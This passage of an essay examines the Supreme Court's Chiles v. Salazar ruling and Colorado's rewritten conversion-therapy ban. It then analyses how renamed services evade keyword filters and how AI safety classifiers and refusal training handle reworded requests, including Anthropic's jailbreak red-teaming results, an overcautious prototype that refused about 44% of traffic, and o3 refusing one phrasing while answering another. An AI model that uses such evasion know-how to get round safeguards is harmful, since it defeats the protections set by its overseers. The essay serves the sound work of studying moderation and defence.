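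Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, began with the fact that Chiles only talks with her clients. Colorado argued that her talk is a "treatment" and a "therapeutic modality", which states may regulate like any other. Gorsuch responded that speech does not become conduct because a government calls it that. "The First Amendment is no word game," he wrote, and its protections cannot be "renamed away". Critics of the providers had argued for years that relabeling a practice does not change it, and the Court applied much the same argument to the state.

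As a fallback, Colorado argued that its law mainly regulates conduct and restricts speech only incidentally. The Court accepts that argument in two situations. One is where the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, as when someone promotes the sale of contraband. The other is where the law applies regardless of the speaker's message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops a protester from burning a flag. Neither situation applied to Chiles. Her clients may lawfully try to change their own behaviour or attractions, and a life coach may lawfully advise them how, so her words were not tied to any separate offence. Colorado's decision not to restrict unlicensed people therefore counted against its law.

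The law's exemptions also counted against it. Chiles could offer a gay client acceptance or assist a client who was changing gender, but she could not help either of them pursue the opposite goal. Gorsuch called this viewpoint discrimination, which the Court treats as the worst kind of restriction on speech. The legislature had presumably added the exemptions to keep ordinary supportive therapy legal, but in court they became the clearest evidence that it had favored one viewpoint.

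Colorado also offered the Supreme Court a narrower reading of its law, which it had not put forward in the lower courts. Gorsuch rejected it in a footnote, partly because it would have left much of the statute's language without effect. The wording was broad enough to cover therapists who adopted a softer aim, and that breadth also prevented the state from defending the law as a narrower ban.

The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without striking down the statute or deciding whether it could survive as applied to talk therapy. Those courts must apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, under which the state must prove that the restriction is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests". Chiles herself accepted that Colorado could forbid physical techniques such as electric shocks.

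### Kagan, Jackson and the standard of care

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but added that a law which restricted a subject without favouring a side "would raise a different and more difficult question". She said Colorado allowed a therapist to tell a minor that changing orientation is impossible, but not that the therapist could help the minor do it. A law banning therapy that affirms a gay or transgender identity would have the same defect, but would favour the opposite side. Courts might not need to apply their strictest test to a law that showed no sign of suppressing an idea, particularly in medicine, where so much care involves speech, but she left that question for another case.

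Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the law did not need to be neutral. In her view, Colorado had banned a harmful treatment, delivered in this case through a therapist's words, and any restriction on speech was incidental. She admitted that the law took a side, but argued that medical standards always do because their purpose is to favor good treatment over bad. States can stop a doctor from encouraging a patient's suicide, or a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less, and nobody expects them to be neutral about either.

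The majority has difficulty answering those examples. Its closest answer is malpractice law, which requires a patient to prove that a professional's breach of duty caused an injury. Gorsuch thought this demanding standard leaves room for protected speech, whereas Colorado threatened to discipline therapists for expressing a view, without requiring proof that anyone had been hurt. But a state may reasonably want to stop a dietician from giving dangerous advice before a patient starves.

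Jackson's approach also has a serious difficulty, which Gorsuch pressed. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. On Jackson's reasoning, a state could then have forbidden counsellors to affirm their gay clients, and courts would probably have upheld the law. Jackson replied that legislatures can change a law when medical opinion changes, and that judges should be suspicious of a law that departs from current medical opinion. Neither safeguard would have helped a gay patient in 1952, because the law would have matched medical opinion at the time.

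The dispute explains why defining the ban by aim had such mixed results. Renaming the sessions does not change their aim, but in talk therapy the main evidence of that aim is what the therapist says about whether a client can or should change. Punishing the aim therefore comes close to punishing an opinion. A ban on electric shocks would not have raised this problem, and a ban defined by aim raises it only when the therapist uses talk alone. Jackson noted that talk is now the predominant form of conversion therapy, so the free speech objection applies most strongly to the largest part of the practice.

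### What the courts did next

On 27 May the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit returned *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) to the trial judge. Judge Harris Hartz dissented, saying that the court could probably have ruled for Chiles itself. He asked why, if the state's interest was so compelling, its law left clergy and other unlicensed people free to offer the same therapy. He added that much of the literature condemning conversion therapy is about these unlicensed providers.

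Legislators have no easy answer to his question. Limiting the ban to licensed professionals leaves providers an easy loophole and makes the state's commitment look weak under strict scrutiny. Extending it to clergy would close the loophole but restrict more speech and raise religious freedom issues. An American legislature could not solve the problem simply by copying Canada's law.

The day after the appeals court acted, the trial judge asked whether Colorado and Chiles could agree on a temporary order, and on 2 June he approved their draft, according to The Gazette's *Judge approves injunction for Colorado Springs counselor after SCOTUS rules* (2026). The order bars the state from enforcing the ban against Chiles's talk-only practice until the case ends. It protects only her, and both sides kept their legal arguments.

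Besides the suit in Michigan, challenges in two other states have gained ground:

- On 2 July a federal appeals court revived a suit by two counsellors against ordinances in Kansas City and Jackson County, Missouri, as Gryboski (2026), in *Appeals court overturns ruling in favor of 'conversion therapy' ban*, reported. Like Colorado's law, the ordinances restrict therapy aimed at change while allowing therapy that affirms an LGBT identity.
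- In Washington State a federal judge partly revived a family therapist's challenge to the state's ban, according to Law360's *Case Challenging Ban On 'Conversion Therapy' Reopened*.

The Oxford Human Rights Hub's commentary *Chiles v. Salazar* criticizes the Court for leaving no principle for telling which laws survive. That criticism is too strong, because the majority plainly left room for bans on physical methods and treated fraud and malpractice as established exceptions or traditions with their own limits. It is fairer for the many laws in between, which regulate what a therapist says without obviously preferring one side. Colorado has since changed its own law to be one of these.

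### Colorado's second definition

House Bill 26-1322 took effect on 1 July 2026. It began as a measure to help former patients sue, but it also rewrote the ban in terms that closely follow Kagan's hint about neutrality.

| Subject | 2019 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | To change orientation or gender identity | To direct a patient toward a "predetermined" orientation or identity, whichever it is |
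| Attraction | Reducing attraction to the same sex | Reducing attraction to any particular sex or gender |
| Behaviour | Efforts to change behaviour or gender expression count as conversion therapy | Counselling about sexual behaviour is exempt unless it directs the patient toward an orientation or identity |
| Gender transition | Assistance is exempt | No separate exemption |
| Providers' claims | Covers anyone who "purports" to change a patient | No equivalent |

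The new wording applies to therapists on both sides. A therapist who decided at the first meeting that a 14-year-old was transgender, and steered every later session towards that conclusion, could now be in breach. Because the wording is neutral, supportive therapists also have to be more careful, and some may avoid the subject. Counselling that offers acceptance remains exempt only if it does not push the patient towards a particular answer.

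The rewrite also weakens the law in one respect. The earlier definition referred to changing behaviour, so it more clearly covered a therapist who helps a gay teenager avoid sexual relationships without trying to change the attraction itself. That therapist now has a better defence. Some ministries had already adopted this softer aim before the rewrite.

Opinions differ on how much the new law changes. The Trevor Project's *Colorado Passes New Law to Protect LGBTQ People* says that it keeps the ban while meeting the Court's objection. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, calls the difference at least "a semantic distinction" but doubts that it is more than that. It also points out that Chiles has always said she starts with no predetermined goals. If the new law's scope depends on the word "predetermined", it may not apply to her at all.

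The definition also covers therapy that seeks to "eliminate or reduce" attraction to a particular sex, and that part does not include the word "predetermined". A counsellor who helps a client weaken an unwanted attraction therefore seems to fall within the definition, even if the client chose the goal. A court could instead read the whole sentence as covering only therapy that directs the patient, because it ends with a reference to the orientation "the patient is directed toward". In June the two sides told the judge that they disagreed about the law's status from 1 July, and that the state was still assessing what the change meant for Chiles.

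A neutral definition could still be struck down because it restricts speech by subject, which the majority said generally triggers strict scrutiny. Only Sotomayor joined Kagan's opinion, and even if they and Jackson all voted to uphold the new law, Colorado would need two more justices. A challenger could also argue that the state's purpose has not changed, because the bill opens with several findings about the harm of trying to change orientation or identity and keeps its exemption for acceptance.

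The provisions on lawsuits instead let a former patient injured by a licensed professional's change efforts sue at any time, unless the old deadline had already passed by 1 July. By its own terms, the bill creates no new cause of action, so its main effect is to give people longer to bring claims such as negligence. A plaintiff must still show what the therapist was trying to do, and must also show that the efforts caused harm. The need to prove harm makes these suits more like the malpractice claims that Gorsuch contrasted with the ban, so the provisions are probably easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge. But the suits come too late to prevent the injury, and a patient may have to prove decades afterwards what a therapist said in a private room.

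## Filters that match words

Colorado's ban still applies to a service that has been renamed, but a keyword filter may well miss an advertisement that uses the new name. Social media platforms have tried using keyword filters against conversion therapy, so there is some direct evidence of how well they work when names change.

### From exact words to patterns

The simplest filter compares a text with a list and flags it if any entry appears, character for character. This is too literal to be much use. An entry for "Ex-Gay Therapy" would not match "ex gay therapy", because a computer treats a capital and a lower-case letter, or a hyphen and a space, as different characters. Engineers therefore tidy the text first, usually by putting it in lower case and replacing punctuation with spaces. They also have to decide whether an entry must match whole words. If it doesn't have to, an entry for "rapist"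 will flag every text containing "therapist".

A pattern is a single entry that matches several strings. It might match both "counseling" and "counselling", or match "change" anywhere within five words of "orientation", which would also flag a university's notice about a change to orientation week. Some filters allow a few wrong letters to catch misspellings. "Conversation" is only two letters longer than "conversion", so a filter that allows two errors will flag a post about "conversation therapy". Looser matching catches more of the text the company wants to stop, but also flags more text it has no reason to stop.

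Companies keep using keyword filters because they are cheap, fast and predictable, since the same text always gets the same result. They are also easy to audit, because anyone with the list can see why the filter stopped a post, and the company can correct a mistake by deleting an entry. In *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) grant that lists of forbidden words are easy to implement and make for a clear-cut policy, but they call keyword searches "notoriously imprecise" and easy to evade. The clarity of the policy makes evasion easier, because a person who can work out which word triggered the filter knows which word to drop.

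### Eight sentences and a block list

The Trevor Project wrote its guide to more than 150 conversion therapy terms to help advocates and policymakers recognise the practice. Suppose a platform bans the promotion of conversion therapy and loads the guide, unchanged, into a filter that looks for whole phrases and ignores capitals and punctuation. The eight test sentences below are invented, and any errors come from using the guide for a purpose it was not meant for.

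| Sentence | Does it promote conversion therapy? | Matching entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We offer reparative therapy for teenagers." | Yes | "Reparative Therapy" | Rightly stopped |
| "Reintegrative therapy can make your son straight." | Yes | None | Miss |
| "Our coaches help men overcome unwanted same-sex attraction." | Yes | None | Miss |
| "Conversion counselling for young Christians, now online." | Yes | None | Miss |
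| "I went through conversion therapy at 15 and am still recovering." | No, a survivor's account | "Conversion Therapy" | False alarm |
| "The Supreme Court has ruled on Colorado's conversion therapy law." | No, a news report | "Conversion Therapy" | False alarm |
| "Our clinic offers support for gender identity transitioning." | No, affirming care | "Support for Gender Identity Transitioning" | False alarm |
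| "This course teaches healthy sexuality to pupils aged 14." | No, a school | None | Rightly allowed |

The filter stops four sentences, and only one of them is an advertisement. It misses "reintegrative therapy" because the guide omits that name, along with "SAFE-T" and "healthy sexuality". The guide does contain "Counseling for Unwanted Same-Sex Attraction" and "Unwanted Same-Sex Attraction Treatment", but the coaches' advertisement gets through because it uses neither full phrase. Long entries are hard to match, and some are redundant. The entry "conversion therapy" already catches any text containing "Identity Conversion Therapy".

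The Christian counsellors escape through British spelling. The guide uses the American "counseling", and a simple pattern would fix that.

The clinic's sentence is the most awkward case. The guide doesn't explain why it lists "Support for Gender Identity Transitioning", though perhaps some provider has used the phrase to disguise conversion therapy. But the phrase normally describes care that Colorado's 2019 ban expressly allowed. "Gender Reassignment Counseling" has the same problem, and a filter for "Aversion Therapy" would also block articles about an old treatment for smoking and drinking.

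### What longer lists do to precision and recall

A filter's precision is the share of stopped texts that are prohibited, and its recall is the share of prohibited texts that it stops. In the example, one of the four stopped sentences was an advertisement for conversion therapy, so precision is 25%. The filter caught one of four such advertisements, so recall is also 25%. Accepting both spellings of "counselling" would raise precision to 40% (two of five) and recall to 50% (two of four), so a company should fix its patterns before it looks for new words.

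Eight sentences can illustrate the kinds of error but not how often each occurs. The counts below, also invented, are for a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts about sexuality, gender and therapy, 200 of which promote conversion therapy. Each row keeps the terms from the rows above it.

| Block list | Promotions caught (of 200) | Permitted posts stopped | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original list | 80 | 320 | 20% | 40% |
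| Add "reintegrative therapy" and "SAFE-T" | 110 | 340 | 24% | 55% |
| Add "same-sex attraction" | 160 | 690 | 19% | 80% |
| Add "healthy sexuality" | 170 | 1,320 | 11% | 85% |

Adding a term can never lower recall on a fixed set of posts. It raises precision only if the share of promotions among the extra posts it stops is higher than the list's current precision. "Reintegrative therapy" and "SAFE-T" together stop 50 more posts, of which 30 are promotions. That is 60%, compared with the list's 20%, so precision rises. Precision falls with "same-sex attraction", which stops 400 more posts, including 50 promotions, and with "healthy sexuality", which stops 640 more, including ten promotions.

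A distinctive new name is well worth adding to the list, at least until its users drop it. The trouble comes from ordinary phrases, which The Trevor Project's researchers saw therapists switching to.

Now suppose the people behind half of the 170 promotions reword them. The unchanged full list catches only 85, and recall drops to about 43%. Survivors, journalists and sex educators have no reason to change how they write, so the 1,320 false alarms remain. Precision falls to 6%, which means that almost everything the list stops comes from people it was never meant to stop. The company could delete the older terms, but then providers could go back to using them.

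The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does with a match. If it deletes the post, it may delete a survivor's, which is a serious mistake. If it only shows the survivor a box with a helpline number, the mistake is minor, so the company can use a much longer list of words.

### What happened after platforms banned it

In July 2020 Facebook and Instagram said they would ban all content promoting conversion therapy. Twitter said its rules already covered the practice, and TikTok announced its own ban that October. In June 2021, *The “ex-gay” conversion therapy movement has found a home on TikTok* (Little and January, 2021), an investigation for the watchdog Media Matters, described videos whose makers claimed that Jesus had freed them from homosexuality. Several had around 250,000 views or more, and one had nearly a million. By late August TikTok had blocked searches for "ex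 gay" and "exgay" and attached a notice about hateful behaviour.

Only two of the 11 videos that Little and January describe contain either spelling in the words quoted. Blocking searches for those spellings would have done little about the other nine, which users could find in other ways. Not all of the videos were clearly conversion therapy. A person who credits God with a change of orientation is giving a testimony and may have no treatment to sell, but TikTok's rule was broad enough to cover anyone promoting the idea that nobody is born gay.

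The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), an American campaign group, has done the widest testing. For its January 2022 report, *Conversion Therapy Online*, researchers in the United States, Australia, Ireland, Germany, Colombia and Kenya searched for a list of terms in four languages on Google, Bing, Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. They took screenshots and judged whether the results were "authoritative", roughly meaning that they came from medical bodies or scientific publications, or from journalists and advocates who relied on such sources.

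Search results were generally good for the older names and poor for the newer ones. In Australia, Google gave highly authoritative results for "conversion therapy", "ex-gay therapy" and "gay cure". For "reintegrative therapy", it returned about a dozen links to the work of Joseph Nicolosi Jr., who promotes the therapy, and only the last two links on the page led to authoritative sources. German results were good for nearly every term, which GPAHE attributed partly to the country's ban and its strict law on online hate speech. But the promoters' website dominated the first four German results for "reintegrative therapy".

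GPAHE repeated the searches in 2023, in the United States and in several countries it had not covered before. GPAHE's *Conversion Therapy Online*, the follow-up, used 18 English terms. The American results in English, as of October 2023, were these:

| Platform | Overall result | Terms that still led to promoters |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | Much better than in 2022 | Mainly "overcoming same-sex attraction" |
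| Google | Much worse than Bing | "Unwanted same-sex attraction", "overcoming same-sex attraction", "reintegrative therapy" |
| Facebook | Good for all terms but one | "Overcoming same-sex attraction" |
| Twitter | Mostly unrelated material | Versions of "same-sex attraction" |
| YouTube | Worst of the major platforms | Several, including "gay cure" and "overcoming same-sex attraction" |
| TikTok | No conversion therapy content for any term | None |

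YouTube's information label shows how narrow a word match can be. In English, it appeared on searches for "conversion therapy" and "reparative therapy" but not for the other terms. In Spanish, it appeared only for "conversion therapy".

GPAHE's results show that phrases built around "same-sex attraction" were a problem on most platforms. But they don't support the claim in its press release that the technology companies "all failed" to deal with "unwanted same-sex attraction", which GPAHE describes as the term providers most often use to avoid moderation. TikTok returned nothing for that phrase, and Facebook's only bad term was a different one.

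TikTok's perfect score is weak evidence that its filter works well. GPAHE suspected that TikTok had used the group's own terms for screening, and any filter will do well on a test made from its own list. The score doesn't show whether TikTok blocks names that GPAHE hadn't thought of. An empty search also doesn't prove that the material is gone. The researchers still found a TikTok account for Nicolosi's Reintegrative Therapy Association, and Google's results linked to his page there.

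YouTube had tried removing the provider instead of matching the name. Days after the 2022 report, it deleted the association's account for hate speech, according to Fox Business' *YouTube bans counseling channel for 'hate speech' after 'conversion therapy' report*. The association denies that it offers conversion therapy and says any change in attraction is a by-product of treating trauma. By the time of the follow-up, GPAHE had found Nicolosi's videos on YouTube again, under the title "Reintegrative Therapy Stories".

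Much of the gap between old and new names may also have a simpler explanation. Critics write about "conversion therapy", so a search for that phrase will find plenty of criticism even if the search engine does nothing special. Few people except its promoters use the phrase "reintegrative therapy", so a search engine that simply matches words will find them. Bing's results got better after GPAHE met one of its engineers in 2022, so some of the improvement was probably deliberate. But the platforms don't publish their methods, and GPAHE, which wants this material removed, judged the results by hand. Its findings are good evidence that renamed services were easy to find in 2022 and 2023, but weaker evidence about which filters let them through.

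Someone can also reach a promoter of conversion therapy without typing the name of any therapy. *Google Sends Parents of LGBTQ Kids to Conversion Therapy Websites* (Uncloseted Media, September 2025) reported on searches a parent might make. Uncloseted Media asked people in Taiwan, Lebanon, China, Hong Kong, Canada and India to try similar queries, and all of them got Focus on the Family, a Christian organisation that GPAHE counts among the practice's keenest supporters, as a top result. The check was informal, but it suggests that no list of therapy names would catch these searches.

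Of the six platforms that the advocacy group GLAAD assessed for its *2026 Social Media Safety Index*, only TikTok and the three owned by Meta (Facebook, Instagram and Threads) prohibit content promoting conversion therapy services. YouTube and X, formerly Twitter, do not. Meta says it needs "additional information and/or context to enforce" its rule, which GLAAD compares unfavourably with TikTok's outright prohibition. But Meta has a point, because the survivor and the advertiser in the worked example can use the same two words, and a moderator needs context to tell them apart.

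GLAAD itself accuses platforms of disproportionately removing, hiding and demonetising LGBTQ people's own posts, and recommends that automated systems flag content for human review instead of removing it. It gives no rate for these false alarms, so the size of the problem is unclear, but a block list of words like "gay" and "gender identity" would probably make it worse.

### Research on coded language

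Moderators in other fields have had the same problem for longer, and researchers have tried to help them update their lists. In 2021 Zhu and colleagues built a system to find euphemisms for drugs, weapons and sex in online posts. It hid known terms, such as "marijuana", and used a language model to predict which other words would fit the gap. It discarded sentences with too little context to suggest the missing word, then ranked the candidates. At best, 40–45% of the top 20 were real euphemisms. This was a large improvement on earlier methods and would have given moderators useful leads, but a company that automatically blocked all 20 would have blocked mostly innocent words.

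Moderators who identify a euphemism still have to decide how to handle it. Zhu and colleagues point out that adding a word like "pot" to a block list is hopeless because it can mean a drug or a saucepan. The phrase "healthy sexuality" presents the same problem.

Five years later, *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle in posts that glorify eating disorders. The researchers write that users answer each ban with new terms, or adopt harmless ones because a platform can't block them without stopping innocent use. In short videos, the message may lie in a combination of picture, song and caption, each innocuous on its own, so a word filter has nothing to match. They propose a collection of examples that people familiar with the community would keep updating and clinicians would check.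 This approach hasn't yet been shown to keep up, but it does allow for lists going out of date.

Banned material can also survive without being reworded. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, used accounts that imitated teenagers to collect 186,727 videos over six months from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. They classed about 6% as potentially harmful to teenagers. Of those, 11% used disguised wording or imagery and 23% used visual or other noise to confuse detection, so roughly two thirds or more used neither. Yet up to 96% of the harmful videos were still available a month later. Zhou and colleagues identified the videos with their own classifier, so the count may miss the best-disguised ones. Still, much of the harmful material apparently stayed up without any disguise. They also found that harmful videos fell by more than 75% during an official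 crackdown in 2025.

### The cost of being hard to understand

A message reworded to escape a filter may also be harder for its readers to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They wrote 20 short false claims about COVID-19 and altered each one in seven ways at five strengths, which produced 700 versions. Seven language models then judged whether each version was misinformation and tried to recover the original words.

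Both detection and comprehension generally fell as the alterations got heavier. The most detailed results are for GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. With the most obscure kind of substitution, it missed half the claims once about 2.7 words had changed. But a single change cut its success at recovering the original to 40%, so the claims became unintelligible before they became safe from detection. With one of the mildest kinds of alteration, most words stayed easy to recover, and the model still caught more than 80% of the claims at the highest strength.

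The models stood in for both readers and moderators, with no human participants. The comprehension test required the model to reproduce the missing words almost exactly. Readers can understand a paraphrase without guessing which words it replaced, so the test probably exaggerates how much rewording reduces comprehension. Fillies and colleagues add that people who share a vocabulary can understand much heavier alterations than outsiders can.

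The checks in this experiment were language models, which can detect meaning to some extent. A plain keyword filter would have failed much sooner, because a writer can get past it by changing the one listed word, and any reader will still understand the message.

Conversion therapy providers still face some of the trade-off between advertising clearly and avoiding filters. Almost any parent understands "unwanted same-sex attraction", so the phrase is good advertising, but it is also easy to add to a blocklist. "Sexual wholeness" is harder to block, but a parent may not realise what is on offer. That matters less when clients come through a church or by word of mouth, as many do, because someone has already explained the service.

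Rewording a request to an AI model carries even less risk than rewording an advertisement, which has to make sense to strangers. The request only has to make sense to the model, and current models handle paraphrase easily. If a keyword filter is the only safeguard, there will always be wordings that the filter misses and the model understands.

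## Classifiers and models that judge meaning

A keyword filter misses a renamed service because it compares spellings. AI companies also use classifiers, and they train their main models to refuse some requests. These classifiers and models respond to a text's meaning as well as its words, so they can catch wordings that nobody has listed. But their mistakes are harder to predict than a filter's, and nobody can fix one by deleting an entry from a list.

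### How a classifier learns a category

Suppose a platform wants a classifier to detect posts that promote conversion therapy. Its staff collect and label several thousand posts. An advertisement for reparative therapy counts as promotion, but a survivor's account does not.

Developers often build the classifier on a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The model turns each post into a long list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. "We can make your son straight" and "your boy could become heterosexual" share only the word "your", but their numbers will probably be close.

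In the simplest design, the classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Its first scores are little better than guesses. Training improves them by penalizing mistakes. If staff labelled a post as promotion and the classifier gives it a score of p, a common penalty is −ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and about 1.20 for a score of 0.3. For a permitted post, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), which rises with the score. The training software adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the total penalty. Developers usually stop when the scores no longer improve on posts that they kept out of training.

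OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples. If every advertisement in the training set contains "therapy" and few permitted posts do, the classifier can keep its training error low by relying on that word alone. The platform would then have a keyword filter, but nobody could read its list of keywords.

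### What a threshold can fix

The invented scores below are for the eight sentences from the block list example, plus a vaguer advertisement for a retreat.

| Text | Does it promote conversion therapy? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for "reparative therapy" | Yes | 0.97 |
| Advertisement for "reintegrative therapy" | Yes | 0.93 |
| Coaches for "unwanted same-sex attraction" | Yes | 0.84 |
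| "Conversion counselling for young Christians" | Yes | 0.72 |
| Survivor's account | No | 0.55 |
| Retreat that promises "sexual wholeness" | Yes | 0.41 |
| Clinic that supports gender transition | No | 0.30 |
| News report on Colorado's law | No | 0.18 |
| School course on "healthy sexuality" | No | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the platform stops three of the five advertisements and no permitted text. A threshold of 0.6 is better because it stops a fourth advertisement and still no permitted text. To stop the retreat advertisement as well, the platform has to lower the threshold to about 0.4, which also stops the survivor's text.

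No threshold blocks the retreat's text and allows the survivor's, because the survivor's has the higher score. Moving the threshold only changes which mistakes the platform makes. Changing the order of the scores takes better training, perhaps with a few hundred more survivors' accounts among the permitted examples.

### Wordings the classifier has never seen

A classifier can catch an unfamiliar paraphrase if the underlying language model represents it with numbers close to those of known advertisements. For example, "reintegrative therapy can make your son straight" could get a high score even if the name "reintegrative therapy" never appeared in training, because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning plain.

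A paraphrase can still get through if the classifier learned to rely on a word that the paraphrase leaves out, or if the training examples all came from websites and the new post is in teenage slang. Sometimes the meaning isn't in the text. A person who had never heard of the retreat couldn't tell from "sexual wholeness" what it sells, and neither could a better classifier. The platform has to find out some other way, for example from a former client.

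### Training from a written list

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to make its classifiers depend less on wording by controlling the examples they learn from. It starts with a written list of permitted and prohibited content, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, in which prohibited content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Permitted content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, so a parent's question about bleach is allowed.

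A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Other software translates, paraphrases and otherwise alters them, while each keeps its original label. This teaches the classifier that the wording can vary while the category stays the same. The developers also add simulated attempts at evasion and a large pool of harmless requests.

Anthropic trained one classifier to score requests and another to score answers. The second updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word), so the system can stop an answer mid-sentence.

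Anthropic first tested a prototype of its classifiers by inviting 405 people to get past it, with rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a single method that would extract answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A filter that refuses that much would block many weapons requests even if it couldn't distinguish them from harmless ones, so the result is weak evidence that the classifiers could tell the two apart.

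An improved version is better evidence. Sharma and colleagues expanded the permitted side of the list and tried many combinations of thresholds. They kept the one that caught the most disguised requests within fixed limits on false alarms, such as a rise of no more than half a percentage point on one set of ordinary conversations.

They then tested the system on 5,681 requests about chemical weapons, disguised in ways the training examples had not included. It blocked more than 95%, whereas the main model's own refusals blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

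The classifiers had evidently learned more than a set of phrases. Detection also generally improved when the researchers added more examples and more ways of altering them. However, all the disguised requests came from just ten underlying questions, and language models graded the results. False alarms also rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry, as one would expect, because these are the permitted questions that most resemble the prohibited ones.

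Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of prompts from the prototype's testers on a model with no safety training, and it gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only about 16% of them. The researchers think this was probably because testers had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to disguise them. Ordinary refusal training lowered the figure to 14%, a classifier on requests lowered it to 2%, and classifiers on both requests and answers lowered it to 0.5%.

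### Reading the answer beside the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to this system. The main change is that a classifier reads the answer together with the request. An answer such as "Yes, every Tuesday at four" could be about piano lessons or a drug delivery, and the classifier can't tell which without the request.

Reading both for every conversation takes a lot of computation, so the final system starts with a check that needs less, called a probe. The main model already turns the conversation into numbers to write its reply, and the probe scores those numbers with one set of weights. In training, the developers averaged the probe's output over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single alarming word would not trigger it.

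If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The probe can be overcautious because its false alarms only use some extra computing time.

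Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system:

| System | Serious failures per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer read together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same, in two stages | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system, with a probe | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

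The researchers compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their table allows a fairer comparison with a rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. Against that version, refusals fell by about a third and compute fell by much more. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

The final failure rate is also based on a single serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four, so the system is probably better, but it is hard to know by how much. The refusal figures include requests that the system was right to stop, so the false alarm rate must be lower than the refusal rate. It can be that low partly because the system covers only a few kinds of weapon. Promotion of conversion therapy would be harder to classify because so much ordinary writing about religion,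 sex and counselling resembles it.

### Models that read the policy

When a new name for conversion therapy appears, a platform with a traditional classifier may need to collect examples and retrain the classifier. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, as an alternative. The platform gives one of these models a written policy with each text. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a decision and its reasoning.

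A platform could write a policy against efforts to change a person's orientation, whatever the provider calls them, and add that some providers use the term "reintegrative therapy". The new wording would apply from the next post onwards. The platform could also exempt survivors' accounts of their experiences in one sentence, without finding hundreds of examples.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which models judged each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right for all of them. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was adapted from. Safety Reasoner, a similar tool that OpenAI uses internally, scored 52.2%.

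The scoring makes these figures look worse than they are. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 85% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five right only about 44% of the time. On OpenAI's public moderation examples from 2022, the safeguard model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 82.9%, slightly above the general model's 80.4%. The extra training seems to have helped more with applying several policies together than with this older test.

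OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, should examine. If a classifier misses a renamed request, the request may never reach Safety Reasoner, which could have identified what it meant.

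The written reasoning makes a decision easier to check, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented content or misstate the policy. A moderator can use the reasoning as a clue to the decision, but can't be sure that it gives the real grounds.

A policy written for a model to read can also become very long. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses a separate document for each category, and a language model reads the whole document for every conversation. Its definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, even though its developers keep a rule only if removing it would leave some borderline case undecided. Legislators face the same pressure to add detail when they write exemptions, such as Canada's carefully worded one for exploring identity. A longer definition settles more cases but is harder to understand for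 the people who have to follow it.

### Judging the answer instead of the asker

Rewording a request has got past models' refusals many times. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example. OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material. It refused the one that sounded slightly more like a plan to do harm and answered the other in full.

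OpenAI trained o3 to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This was in effect a rule by aim, with the user's wording as the main evidence. For GPT-5, the company used a method it calls safe-completion, which concentrates on what the answer would enable someone to do. The revised policy on wrongdoing is much closer to a rule by effect, since an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier.

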